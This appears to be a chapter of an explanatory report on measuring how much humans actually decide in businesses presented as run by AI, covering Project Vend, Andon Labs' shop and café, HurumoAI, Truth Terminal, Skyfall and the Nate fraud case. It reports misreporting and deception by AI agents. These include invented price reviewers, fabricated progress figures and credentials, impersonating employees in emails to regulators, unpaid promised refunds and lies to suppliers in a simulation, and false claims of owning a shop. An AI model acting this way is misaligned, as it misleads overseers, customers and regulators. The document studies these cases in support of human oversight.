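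Two separate records of an owner's interventions can be used to estimate how many are missing from both. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner logged 60, and a search of emails and logins found 45, of which 36 were also in her log. The search caught 36 of her 60, or 60%. If it caught the same proportion of all interventions, there were 45 ÷ 0.6, or 75, in total. The two records contain 69 between them, so about six are in neither. This assumes that being missing from one record doesn't make an intervention more likely to be missing from the other. An owner who hides her work will try to keep it out of both, which makes the estimate too low.

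The most direct check is to run the business without the owner. For two weeks, she gives up her passwords, software approves payments below a safe limit, and an independent person holds the off switch. The investigator then compares the important decisions from that period with those from two ordinary weeks. The decision log should also cover the week before her absence, since an owner who expects to be away may place the difficult orders early.

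Two weeks without a problem while the owner is away doesn't prove that a shop can run without them. A shop that needs rescuing three times a month on average, at random moments, still has about a 25% chance of going two weeks without needing a rescue. A longer absence is more informative but puts more of the owner's money at risk.

Feng and colleagues propose a similar test for agents, called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a human gives approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds, and records what kind of help was necessary. This measures the *least* human involvement an agent needs, but a real owner may do much more. For example, the bicycle shop might have been able to survive September without its owner, even if she made every important choice.

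### From the answers to a verdict

Four questions are enough for a first judgement:

1. Would many of the important decisions have gone differently with a stand-in who approved everything and otherwise did nothing?
2. If so, was it the owner who made the difference, or someone else?
3. If not, had a human already settled most of those decisions through instructions?
4. Do outside records match the log, and does the log cover every run?

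| Pattern of answers | Verdict it supports |
|---|---|
| The owner changed many important decisions | She runs the business with an AI's help, however few of the decisions involved her |
| Someone else changed many of them | That person runs much of the business, and the owner may be only nominal |
| Nobody changed many, but human instructions had settled most of them | The AI carries out a human's plan |
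| Nobody changed many, and the instructions left most of them open | The AI directs the business, and human intervention is thin |
| Outside records contradict the log, or runs are missing | The log can't support a claim in either direction |

No accepted threshold separates "few" changed decisions from "many". The owner's involvement is hard to call thin if she changed 12 of 30 decisions, but it would almost certainly be thin if she changed only 1. Cases in between need a description of which decisions she changed, because choosing what the shop sells may matter more than correcting ten orders.

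A verdict on who decides can also go out of date. Feng and colleagues want outside bodies to certify an agent's maximum level of autonomy, and the certificate would lapse whenever the agent's tools or setting changed. An owner should likewise start a new log after installing a new model or letting the AI pay suppliers without asking.

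## Shops run by AI models under a researcher's eye

Since 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI models by giving them real businesses, have put models in charge of vending machines, a gift shop and a café. Founders who market their AI as autonomous have a reason to hide the times a person had to rescue it, but these researchers treat such rescues as findings and publish many of them. However, Andon Labs took part in every venture and supplied much of the evidence, so the accounts support one another less strongly than a bank statement would support them.

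### One month with a fridge

In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the trial, reprints part of the model's instructions, which began by describing it as the owner of a vending machine. Under these instructions, it had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. In fact the model owned nothing, and people had chosen the site, the kind of business and the goal before it made its first decision.

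The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose what to stock, what to charge, when to reorder and how to answer customers. The customers were Anthropic employees, who wrote to it on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and change the checkout prices. Its email tool couldn't send real emails. Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler without telling the model, and sent people to restock the fridge for an hourly fee.

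Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products and refused orders for harmful substances, but it lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which cost $15 online, but Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had invented. It quoted prices for tungsten cubes without looking up what they cost, and buying a large batch to sell below cost caused the steepest fall in the shop's value. Customers also talked it into giving them discount codes and free items. One employee asked whether a 25% staff discount made sense when nearly every customer was on the staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to drop the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

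On the night of 31 March, Claudius began claiming to be human, and the next morning it promised to deliver orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic says that employees questioned Claudius but doesn't mention anyone switching it off or restarting it. The company says it doesn't fully understand how Claudius recovered.

These losses are useful evidence that Claudius had real authority over prices. A person secretly running the shop probably wouldn't have sold metal cubes below cost, or brought back the discounts within days of agreeing to end them. Good advice from a human changed Claudius's prices only briefly.

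People influenced the shop in other ways. One employee's joke request started the trade in cubes, and another's suggestion led to a pre-order service. Andon Labs, as wholesaler, could have refused or delayed an order, but Anthropic doesn't say whether this ever happened. Anthropic also doesn't give the starting balance or name the holder of the Venmo account that received customers' payments.

### More profit and more rules

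Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) covers the following months, when the shop expanded to New York and London and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic presents the profits only as charts. The business's AI chief executive gave a few figures in a message, including revenue of $2,649.20 towards a quarterly target of $15,000. It put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too small, so these messages are not reliable as accounts.

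It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the model, because Anthropic and Andon Labs changed many things at once. They replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. They gave Claudius a customer database, a web browser, payment links that let it collect money before ordering, and a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. They also rewrote its instructions to make it research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them.

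Anthropic counts these required procedures among the most effective changes. The shop quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic. People designed the procedures that the model followed. Andon Labs also bought a laser engraver, which made it much easier to profit from tungsten cubes, but Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's accounts included the cost. Customers helped too, because they had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

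The new AI managers had mixed results. Clothius, an agent that designed T-shirts and other branded goods, had several profitable products. The chief executive, Seymour Cash, was supposed to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, both of which gave up the whole price. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the business made money despite Seymour Cash.

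A cleaner test would have run the new model with the old instructions, and the old model with the new ones, during the same weeks. Without that comparison, one can say only that human redesign probably accounts for a large part of the gain. The better models may also have been necessary, since a weaker one might not have used the new tools well.

Claudius also had to go to a person before every purchase because it had no way to pay suppliers. An owner who approves every payment can still leave every decision to the AI, and Anthropic doesn't report how many purchases its human checkers refused or changed.

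Some interventions clearly changed the outcome. An engineer asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign. Another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures, and Cash cancelled the deal. When a customer reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire him as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, until a colleague pointed out that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone. After some employees convinced Claudius that a man named Mihir had won an election for chief executive, the project's overseers had to take back control and give the post to Cash. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support".

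Anthropic then let reporters at the Wall Street Journal attack both the early and the later set-up. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) says that the agent in the newsroom had to order stock, set prices and make a profit. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the machine went bankrupt after the reporters manipulated it into giving away its entire inventory. The customers determined those outcomes, but it would be odd to say that they ran the business, because they exploited it much as shoplifters do, and the owner bore the loss.

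### A person at the last click

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, probably including some from Project Vend. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports more than $14,000 in sales, or about $2,000 a machine, and says that the AI agents "make all business decisions". A few pages later it says that none of them had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention from the Andon Labs team". If the team intervened regularly, the agents can't have made all the decisions.

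The examples suggest that people mostly stepped in just before money or a message went out. Customers copied the Slack profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to sell them MacBooks for $5 each, but a human had to complete the purchase, and nobody placed the order. When a customer asked for language-processing algorithms, another agent drafted an email to MIT about licensing some, but the email failed human review. Staff also paid refunds by hand. Once, when they didn't answer for a while, the chief executive agent filled its notes with entries about a "nuclear" payment crisis.

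Humans also steered the agents by reminding them of their goal. One agent ran a "happy hour" that offered everything for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. It sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. After someone asked whether the offer was financially viable, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and eventually cancelled the orders. The cancellation would appear in an activity log as the agent's own act, though it began with a human's question.

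The pranks worked rather like planted errors, which test whether an owner is paying attention. The human at the checkout passed that test in the MacBook case, which is better evidence of attention than a long run of approvals. But Andon Labs chose which cases to publish, and it doesn't say how many bad orders got through.

The report also shows that an AI can give a false answer when asked who is in charge. Lukas Petersson, one of Andon Labs' founders, asked an agent to say who made sure its prices were fair. It said that a pricing and finance team reviewed every change, and when he asked for names, it gave four, all of people who did not exist. An outsider who believed the answer would have concluded that humans ran the business.

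### Andon Market in San Francisco

Andon Labs' most ambitious venture is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district that opened in April 2026 under an AI agent named Luna. The shop's home page advertised an "AI-owned boutique" and named Luna as "Owner", and Luna told Sherwood News that it owned and operated the shop. Luna does not own it. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) traces the shop to a parent company called Vendings and Stuff, which Andon Labs fully owns. Claudius had picked that name for its vending business.

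Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the AI agent Luna $100,000 and a corporate card (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). The full lease costs $270,000, nearly three times Luna's budget, so humans had made the largest financial commitment before Luna started. They also chose the street and the type of business. According to SFist (2026), the remaining instructions were little more than to open a physical shop, spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit.

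Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) says that the AI agent, Luna, decides what to sell and how much to charge. Luna also found painters on Yelp and gave them instructions by phone, arranged rubbish collection and a security system, and advertised for staff. It held about 20 job interviews by video call with its camera off, and turned down computer science and physics students because they lacked retail experience. Some of its choices were poor enough to suggest that nobody was correcting them. It bought too many kinds of scented candle, scheduled no staff for opening day, and charged $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25.

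Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). A Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting adds that the start-up's team handles personnel matters, including wages when Luna cancels a shift. When Luna scheduled too few workers for busy weekends, it changed the decision after a discussion with the team. A separate program checks Luna's behaviour against its instructions and alerts Andon Labs to violations, and staff can then step in over Slack. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), citing the German magazine Spiegel, reports that Andon Labs has intervened several times because Luna didn't reliably follow employment law unless the workers watched for problems themselves. Petersson's claim, quoted in Fortune, that these ventures have zero human "decision-makers" is therefore too strong.

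About two weeks after the opening, someone in an online discussion asked for logs separating human decisions from those of the AI, Luna. In its reply, Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, Luna claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and lists orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that it says no human approved first. Luna takes broken tools, missing capabilities and "strategic uncertainties" to "the Board", apparently people at Andon Labs. The reply includes no log. Luna says it owns the outcomes, and suggests that this is the real question.

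This addresses who bears the result instead of who decides, and its answer is wrong, because Andon Labs owes the rent if the shop fails. The mention of strategic uncertainties matters more, because the Board could make most of the important decisions even if very few decisions reach it. Only a record of the questions and answers would show whether it does.

The shop is doing badly. After about five months, it had a little over $60,000 of its budget left and had made about $20,000 in sales, or roughly $130 a day, etailment reports. Luna had calculated that the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had also forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely at the time. Slashdot reported in September that a visitor to the shop found no customers.

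The published figures probably understate the shop's costs. Luna can have spent at most about $60,000, counting both sales and the money drawn from the budget. Five months' rent comes to $37,500, and Andon Labs owes Anthropic about $20,000 for use of the model. That would leave about $2,500 for stock, decoration and the wages of two full-time workers. Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some of the bills from outside the budget, and an owner who quietly covers costs is doing something important for the business.

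Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop except to market Andon Labs. The founders call it research and say they don't want a chain of shops. Either way, Andon Labs, not Luna, decides whether the shop stays open, and it has reasons to keep paying for a shop that an ordinary owner might have closed by now.

### Who fired the late worker?

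In August 2026 Andon Labs disclosed that Luna had dismissed a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. News Anyway's account makes it possible to divide the decision into steps:

1. Luna wrote an attendance policy after the shop opened.
2. It lost track of the policy, and the lateness continued for months.
3. Andon Labs prompted it to search its memory for existing policies and to assess whether the worker was still a good fit.
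4. Luna recommended "parting ways" with the worker.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, notes that Luna had forgotten its own policy, while HRKatha (2026) says more directly that the firing "was not entirely autonomous". Step 3 mattered more than the review in step 5, which has attracted attention because a human had the last word. If the humans had been replaced by someone who approved everything and did nothing else, that person would have approved the dismissal but never raised the subject, so the worker would probably have stayed. In July, after the firing, an employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna recorded it as "no issue".

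Petersson told Business Insider that the lab would have stepped in if the decision had been illegal or unethical, but that this wasn't necessary. The lab had already intervened, though, by asking whether the employee was still a good fit after 17 late arrivals, a question that somewhat suggests its answer. Andon Labs later replayed the scenario with seven leading AI models. If the replays began with the same question, they can show how readily a model recommends dismissal when asked, but not whether it would have raised the issue unprompted.

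The accounts also conflict about whether the worker was warned. HRKatha says the worker had received repeated warnings and extra training, while etailment reports 27 late arrivals without a warning. The two reports may refer to different people or periods. A dated log would resolve the conflict and show whether Luna or a human gave any warnings.

### The café in Stockholm

Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026, the same month as the San Francisco shop. Its manager, Mona, is an agent that runs on Google's Gemini model and went live on 18 April, according to Business Today (2026). As in San Francisco, people took the first steps. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* says that Andon Labs signed the lease, and Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* says that it then gave the AI the premises and some starting capital. Daily Sabah's *Meet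 Mona* says that the agent was also told to run the café profitably, be friendly, work out the details and ask for new tools if necessary.

Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits for food and outdoor seating, wrote the menu, found suppliers and recruited staff. The café took in 44,000 kronor (about $4,659) in its first two weeks, or about $330 a day. That daily figure is well above the San Francisco shop's average, although a new café with an AI manager will attract some people who come only once.

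Mona plainly did the purchasing. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. It also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Because these goods had arrived, either nobody screened the orders or whoever did let them through. The baristas made corrections afterwards, so some of the café's judgement came from people whose job was supposedly to follow orders.

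PYMNTS also reports that Mona impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Besides putting those employees at risk, this could mislead regulators about who was handling the café's permits, because the emails appear to come from two named people who didn't write them. Signed emails from an AI-run business are therefore poor evidence of human involvement unless login records support them.

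In June, Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) still described the café as a business run by a chatbot, with a human barista taking its orders.

### What a simulated shop leaves out

Before it installed real machines, Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a test in which a language model runs a simulated vending business. Anthropic says the test is meant to measure whether models can work for days or weeks without human intervention. No colleague steps in to point out a relevant law, as one did about onions in Project Vend, so the result can be attributed to the model in a way that Project Vend's profits can't.

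For the same reason, we can learn little from a good score about how much human help a real shop would need. A simulation can include only the problems its designers thought of, and they are unlikely to think of a rigged election for chief executive or a copied Slack profile. It also leaves out landlords, banks and tired employees who open late.

A simulated shop leaves out most of the consequences of an agent's behavior. Daily Sabah reports that in a vending-machine simulation, an agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. According to etailment, Petersson has pointed to tests in which more ruthless models were more profitable. In a real shop, customers who never got their refunds would dispute the charge, and the owner would have to answer them. A model could therefore earn more in a simulation by behaving in ways that would force a real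 owner to intervene more often.

### Who ran each shop

| Venture | Owner | Account holder | Decisions by the AI | Known interventions | Who could stop it | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, first phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs ran it; legal owner not named | Not named | Stock, prices, reorders, replies to customers | Restocking, supply, customers' advice | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Starting balance; any orders the wholesaler refused |
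| Project Vend, later phases | As above | Not named | As above, plus sales targets and branded goods | A check before every purchase, new procedures, the onion contract, the false election | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Purchases refused; the effect of each change |
| Seven vending machines (August 2025) | Apparently Andon Labs | Not named | Stock, prices, suppliers | Email review, final purchase, refunds, reminders about profit | Andon Labs | Number of interventions; bad orders missed |
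| Andon Market | Andon Labs, through Vendings and Stuff | Andon Labs supplied the card; bank account holder unclear | Goods, prices, contractors, recruits, shifts | The firing, employment law, weekend staffing | Andon Labs | A dated log; questions to the Board; bills paid outside the budget |
| Andon Café | Apparently Andon Labs, which signed the lease | Unclear | Menu, suppliers, permits, recruits | Baristas' corrections | Andon Labs | Approval rules; a dated log; later accounts |

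The entries on who could stop each business are inferred from who ran the software and paid the bills, because the published accounts don't describe a timed test of an off switch.

The first month of Project Vend is the strongest candidate for a business that an AI directed with little human intervention. Its instructions let the AI choose the stock and prices, and the known human contributions changed few of the important results. But the business was tiny and lost money that month. In the later phases, the AI did the daily trading under rules that people kept rewriting. Without a record of the refused purchases, it is impossible to say how much more people decided. Human intervention was substantial for the seven machines, where human checks stopped some of the most damaging decisions.

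At Andon Market, who decides depends on the part of the business. Luna directs the buying and pricing. Andon Labs has the final say on employment whenever it chooses to check, and it alone decides whether the shop stays open. An AI seems to direct the café's purchasing too, but there is too little evidence to tell who decides everything else there.

Andon Labs could probably fill most of the gaps in what is known about the San Francisco shop from records it already has, since Slack messages carry timestamps and the monitoring program sends alerts when Luna breaks a rule. One ordinary month of those alerts, along with every question Luna asked the Board and the answer it got, would be enough to test whether people intervene little in the shop.

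## Start-ups and online ventures that advertise an AI in charge

A start-up that is raising money has less reason than a research lab to disclose when a human stepped in. HeyBoss, which builds websites and businesses for clients with teams of AI "executives", attracted attention in 2025 when its founder, Xiaoyin Qu, made an AI avatar its chief executive. According to Fortune's *Would you replace your CEO with an AI avatar* (2025), the avatar assisted in negotiations for a $3.5 million funding round. That is a smaller role than deciding whose money to take, and the avatar's title was good advertising for a company that sells AI executives. Qu says clients need to supply only "general ideas on what to do, what to sell" and a goal, but this means the client still makes the most important choice for a new business, which is what to sell.

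Companies were appointing AI chief executives before today's AI agents existed. In 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon Websoft made an AI called Tang Yu chief executive of a subsidiary, and the spirits company Dictador appointed a robot called Mika as its chief executive. Human executives continued to make the major decisions at both companies, as PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) notes. More recent ventures claim to have handed much more control to an AI.

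### HurumoAI and its human chief executive

The journalist Evan Ratliff started HurumoAI in June 2025 to find out whether AI agents could run a company, and told the story on his podcast, Shell Game. *Episode 8* (2026) calls the company "a startup led by AI agents". Ratliff says in Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up* that the agents are responsible for building and running the company day to day.

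Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* that Ratliff was chief executive alongside an AI co-chief called Kyle. Four more agents covered technology, marketing, personnel and junior sales. He ran them on Lindy.AI, a platform that gives each agent a persona, an email address, a Slack account and a phone number. He decided that they should build a product involving AI agents, since they had some information on the subject. The agents named it Sloth Surf. It browses the web for people tempted to procrastinate, then emails them a summary.

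The agents did sometimes act without Ratliff. Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives*, an extract from his WIRED article, describes an unexpected phone call from Ash, the technology chief. The call suggested that the agents were talking among themselves and "deciding to do things I hadn't directed them to do".

This isn't good evidence of real authority, because the agents' accounts of their work were unreliable. Ash once reported that mobile performance was up 40% when no development work had taken place, and Kyle invented a Stanford degree and a seven-figure investment. Ratliff estimates that about 10% of what they tell him is invented. If each report had an independent 10% chance of being false, a decision based on five reports would rely on at least one false report 41% of the time. Asking again didn't help, because an invention stayed in the agent's memory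 as a fact. Ratliff had to check the work himself, and found that being the only human executive made more work for him.

The agents also managed a human intern, Julia, who knew from the start that her bosses were AIs. An AI avatar interviewed the candidates by video, and Megan, the marketing chief, supervised Julia. The agents gave her tasks and then forgot about them. Megan fired her by voicemail but had no memory of it and later wrote to her on Slack as if she still worked there, so it is hard to call the dismissal a decision.

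Ratliff once joked about a company outing, and the agents exchanged more than 150 messages about venues and dates in two hours, using $30 of computing credit, before he shut them down. At that rate, planning the trip would have used $360 of credit a day, and the company had no income. An owner who simply approved everything would have let them continue until the credit ran out.

By spring 2026, HurumoAI had some users but no revenue or outside investment, though Kyle had been pitching to investors. Rock-Torcivia reports that the agents built a working prototype within three months when Ratliff gave them a highly structured environment, but generally couldn't keep work going without constant prompting.

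Ratliff ran HurumoAI with help from agents that made some of the smaller product choices. His podcast gave him no reason to hide their failures and may have led him to overemphasize them, since an agent planning an imaginary trip makes a better episode than one doing routine work on the website.

### Truth Terminal and the man with the wallet

Truth Terminal is a chatbot that posts jokes, manifestos and artwork on social media. Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher from Wellington, created it in 2024. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons* explains that he started from an open-source Llama model, trained it further through conversations with a modified version of Claude, and gave it "limited autonomy" to post on X. Some people consider it the first AI millionaire.

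The money came from memecoins, crypto tokens whose value depends mostly on a joke and the attention it gets. As Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* tells it, an anonymous user created a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) in October 2024, inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some to its wallet. Another user encouraged the bot to discuss GOAT, it did so, and the price rose as people bought. Promoters of other tokens then sent theirs in the hope of a mention. When the wallet was worth about $40 million, GOAT made up only about $1.5 million of it, less than 4%. (Index.vn dates these figures to April 2024, which must be a mistake, since GOAT didn't exist yet.)

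Most of the fortune therefore came as gifts from people who wanted publicity, and much of its value was only on paper. CryptoRank counted more than 500 kinds of token in the wallet and pointed out that selling them would more or less destroy the projects behind them.

Ayrey explained his own role in a statement on X, which IQ.wiki dates to 21 October 2024. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* reports him as saying that Truth Terminal had written all its tweets itself and that he managed its wallet. He planned to transfer the wallet to a trust or similar legal entity, and promised not to touch its holdings until a transparent governance process was in place. He also disclosed holding 1.25 million GOAT, which others had given him, and said he hadn't traded since the hype began.

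His statement about the wallet is more convincing than his statement about the tweets, because it weakens the story of an AI millionaire that the other statement supports. Even if the bot wrote every word, a person could have decided what the public read, for example by publishing one draft out of twenty. The unpublished drafts, with their dates, would show how much selection took place.

Ayrey also lets the bot make decisions, in a sense, by asking what it wants and working to carry that out, according to BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). But he says it has claimed to be sentient, a forest, a god and Ayrey himself. When the answers vary this much, the person who picks which wish to act on is making much of the decision. Ayrey has compared the wallet to the "trust fund of a child star", which is a fair comparison because the child's performance brings in the money but an adult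 controls it.

He later sold the bot's holdings of another memecoin, Fartcoin, in a private sale. In *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, Jakobson quotes him as saying the tokens had to be "held responsibly". Given his earlier promise, anyone auditing the sale should ask what governance process came before it and whether the bot could have refused.

The planned legal entity became a non-profit foundation meant to ensure Truth Terminal's autonomy until governments give AIs legal rights. Ayrey was still building it in October 2025, a year after he promised the transfer. Whether the foundation moves control away from him will depend on its rules, particularly on who appoints the directors and whether the bot's stated wishes bind them. The rules should also cover who may retrain the model, because anyone who can retrain it can change its stated wishes.

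Truth Terminal's posts attracted the money, but Ayrey has had the authority to decide what to do with it, regardless of any advice he took from the bot.

### Skyfall's promise and its purchases

Skyfall AI, the start-up that operates three small businesses with its Steve agents, announced itself in July 2026 with a plan to buy one company for up to $1 million and double its revenue within six months. According to PYMNTS, the AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, while humans would sign the purchase documents, set up the banking and file the taxes.

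Descriptions differed on how much the AI would control. *Beyond the next word*, by the investor NextView Ventures, promised "virtually no human hands on the wheel". Gizmodo's *This startup wants to buy a company* said the AI would run much of the business as it "gradually reduces human involvement", so humans would be involved at the start. BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* reported a hope for "few, or maybe even no, humans".

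Skyfall's chief executive, Sam Pasupalak, is quoted by Bluewin as saying that the AI's success in running an amusement park in the video game RollerCoaster Tycoon had persuaded the company that the AI could operate a simulated business, and that a real one was the next step. The game requires planning and pricing but leaves out problems such as disputed card payments, so it is weak evidence about how often people would have to help the AI run a real business.

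In July, BetaKit reported that Skyfall was still looking for a business to buy. Skyfall has since bought three companies instead of one. In Stanciuc's report, the human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Neither job was on the July list of what humans would keep. Such oversight is a sensible way to treat customers and investors' money, but it means the AI has less authority than Skyfall advertised.

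Doubling revenue would be a poor test of who decides, even if the AI managed it. Humans chose which companies to buy, and a shop that has always charged too little might double its sales under any manager. A company with sales of $10,000 a month could also meet the target while losing money, by spending $15,000 on advertising to gain another $10,000 in sales.

Buying three companies also makes it more likely that one will double its revenue by luck, so the doubled revenue at one of them is weak evidence about the AI.

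By Skyfall's own account, an AI does much of the daily work under a human who directs it. PYMNTS reports that the company plans to document the experiment publicly, including its failures. A log of human interventions would be the most useful thing it could publish.

### Nate, where people did the AI's work

Other companies do the opposite and sell human labour as automation. Albert Saniger founded Nate in 2018 to make a shopping app that would complete a purchase on any retailer's website with one tap. He pitched investors a digital assistant "able to transact online without human intervention".

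US authorities brought civil and criminal fraud charges against Saniger in April 2025. In its civil complaint, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025), which regulates US investment markets, describes an investor who asked Saniger in February 2020 about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". He answered that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% for the company's target customers. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all the orders by hand at the time.

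In his answer, he excluded failed credit cards and out-of-stock goods, and assumed "a user base that fairly represents the entire world". The investor had asked how often a human stepped in *today*, so a rate for hypothetical users didn't answer the question.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that Nate's true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases. According to the SEC, an employee confirmed to Saniger on Slack in June 2021 that the rate was "essentially zero". That month, Nate closed a funding round of about $34 million and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares. That autumn, simple bots that could handle only websites they had been trained on took over a significant portion of orders.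 This may explain why earlier press reports, cited in Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'*, put the share of orders processed manually in 2021 at between 60% and 100%.

An ordinary product test would not have exposed the alleged concealment. The SEC says Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of investors' email addresses so that workers could rush those orders through. Nate had an internal "automation rate dashboard" with the measurement an auditor would want, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and told employees to keep the rate secret.

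A company's wage bill is harder to fake than a demonstration. Suppose an app handles 10,000 orders a day and a person needs five minutes for each one the software can't finish. If 95% of orders are automatic, the other 500 take about 42 hours of work, or six people on eight-hour shifts. If none are automatic, the company needs more than 100 people. An investor could tell these cases apart from records of payments to contractors, without seeing any code. Placing orders from email addresses that nobody at the company recognised would also have been a better test than a demonstration, especially if the investor timed them, because Saniger claimed an average of ten seconds.

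These are allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty. *The First Real Test*, a June 2026 note by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, described both cases as still at an early stage. Saniger was free on a $250,000 bond, with pretrial motions due in September and a status conference set for 5 November 2026. The firm expects the case to matter because most earlier defendants accused of exaggerating their AI settled, so no trial had tested how far liability extends.

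The SEC says that Saniger controlled every aspect of Nate. If the allegations are true, shoppers chose the goods and contractors typed in the details, so no AI decided anything and the contractors weren't running the business.

### Which warning signs matter

Ratliff needed material for his podcast, Ayrey held the token his bot was discussing, Skyfall is demonstrating its own technology, and Saniger was selling shares. Each of these is an incentive to exaggerate, but such incentives don't distinguish honest founders from dishonest ones, because nearly everyone who starts a company wants money or attention.

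A more useful sign is a verb too strong for the evidence. HurumoAI's agents produced a prototype, but the podcast said they *led* the company. Truth Terminal wrote posts and became a "millionaire", though a man in Wellington held the wallet. ClawBank likewise presented Manfred's paperwork as independence. Replacing the verb with a list of the AI's actions usually shows which decisions it isn't shown to have made.

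Some claims also describe plans, such as a foundation that will protect an AI's autonomy or an AI that will gradually need fewer people. Readers who see these claims second-hand may mistake the plans for current facts, so each claim needs a date and a check of what was true then.

A precise percentage deserves suspicion when nobody says what it is a percentage of. In September 2026, the SEC brought a case involving Cryptoaiml, a supposed trading platform that advertised its AI signals as 98% accurate. Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026) reports the SEC's allegation that the platform had made no trades.

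Secrecy about the human work is the strongest of these signs, especially when a founder hides it from his own staff. It is hard to think of an honest reason to stop most employees from learning how often the product works, though a company may have good reasons to keep its code from competitors. HurumoAI's agents achieved little, but by this measure it looks much better than Nate because Ratliff told his audience what went wrong.

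Exaggeration is becoming riskier for some companies. Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related securities class actions in the first half of 2026, nearly as many as in all of 2025, according to Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026). Those suits mostly threaten companies whose share price can fall, so a private start-up or a memecoin promoter has less to fear from them.

### When a founder's help is normal

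Founders can object that this kind of audit is unfair to new businesses. Every start-up depends at first on its founder, who opens the bank account, answers the first complaints and often does by hand what she hopes to automate later. Founders can also point out that a newly hired manager still makes decisions, even if the founder spent the first month training him.

The objection is right that early human help doesn't prove a human makes the decisions. An AI can choose a product's name or set its prices while a human does much of the other work, as Claudius did in Project Vend. A human who sets up an account or restarts a server isn't making a commercial decision for the AI. Ratliff's rescues don't show that his agents decided nothing, and Steve may still set hundreds of prices even though the Skyfall owner approves some decisions.

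But the objection doesn't justify claiming that the AI is already in charge. A founder who says "we do this by hand today and expect software to do it next year" has told investors what they need to know. Saniger's alleged offence was to describe manual work as automatic, and he could have used the same call centre lawfully if he had disclosed it.

Human help that is needed only during start-up should also decline over time, at least for decisions of the same kind. If a founder changes 12 of 30 important decisions in the first month and 2 of 30 in the sixth, without adding rules that settle them in advance, her claim that the help was temporary is believable. The AI has then probably taken over much of the business. By contrast, HurumoAI's agents still needed constant prompting after most of a year. Nate's alleged automation rate was about zero in February 2020 and still about zero more than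 fifteen months later, when the larger funding round closed.

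## Who is liable when the owner did not decide

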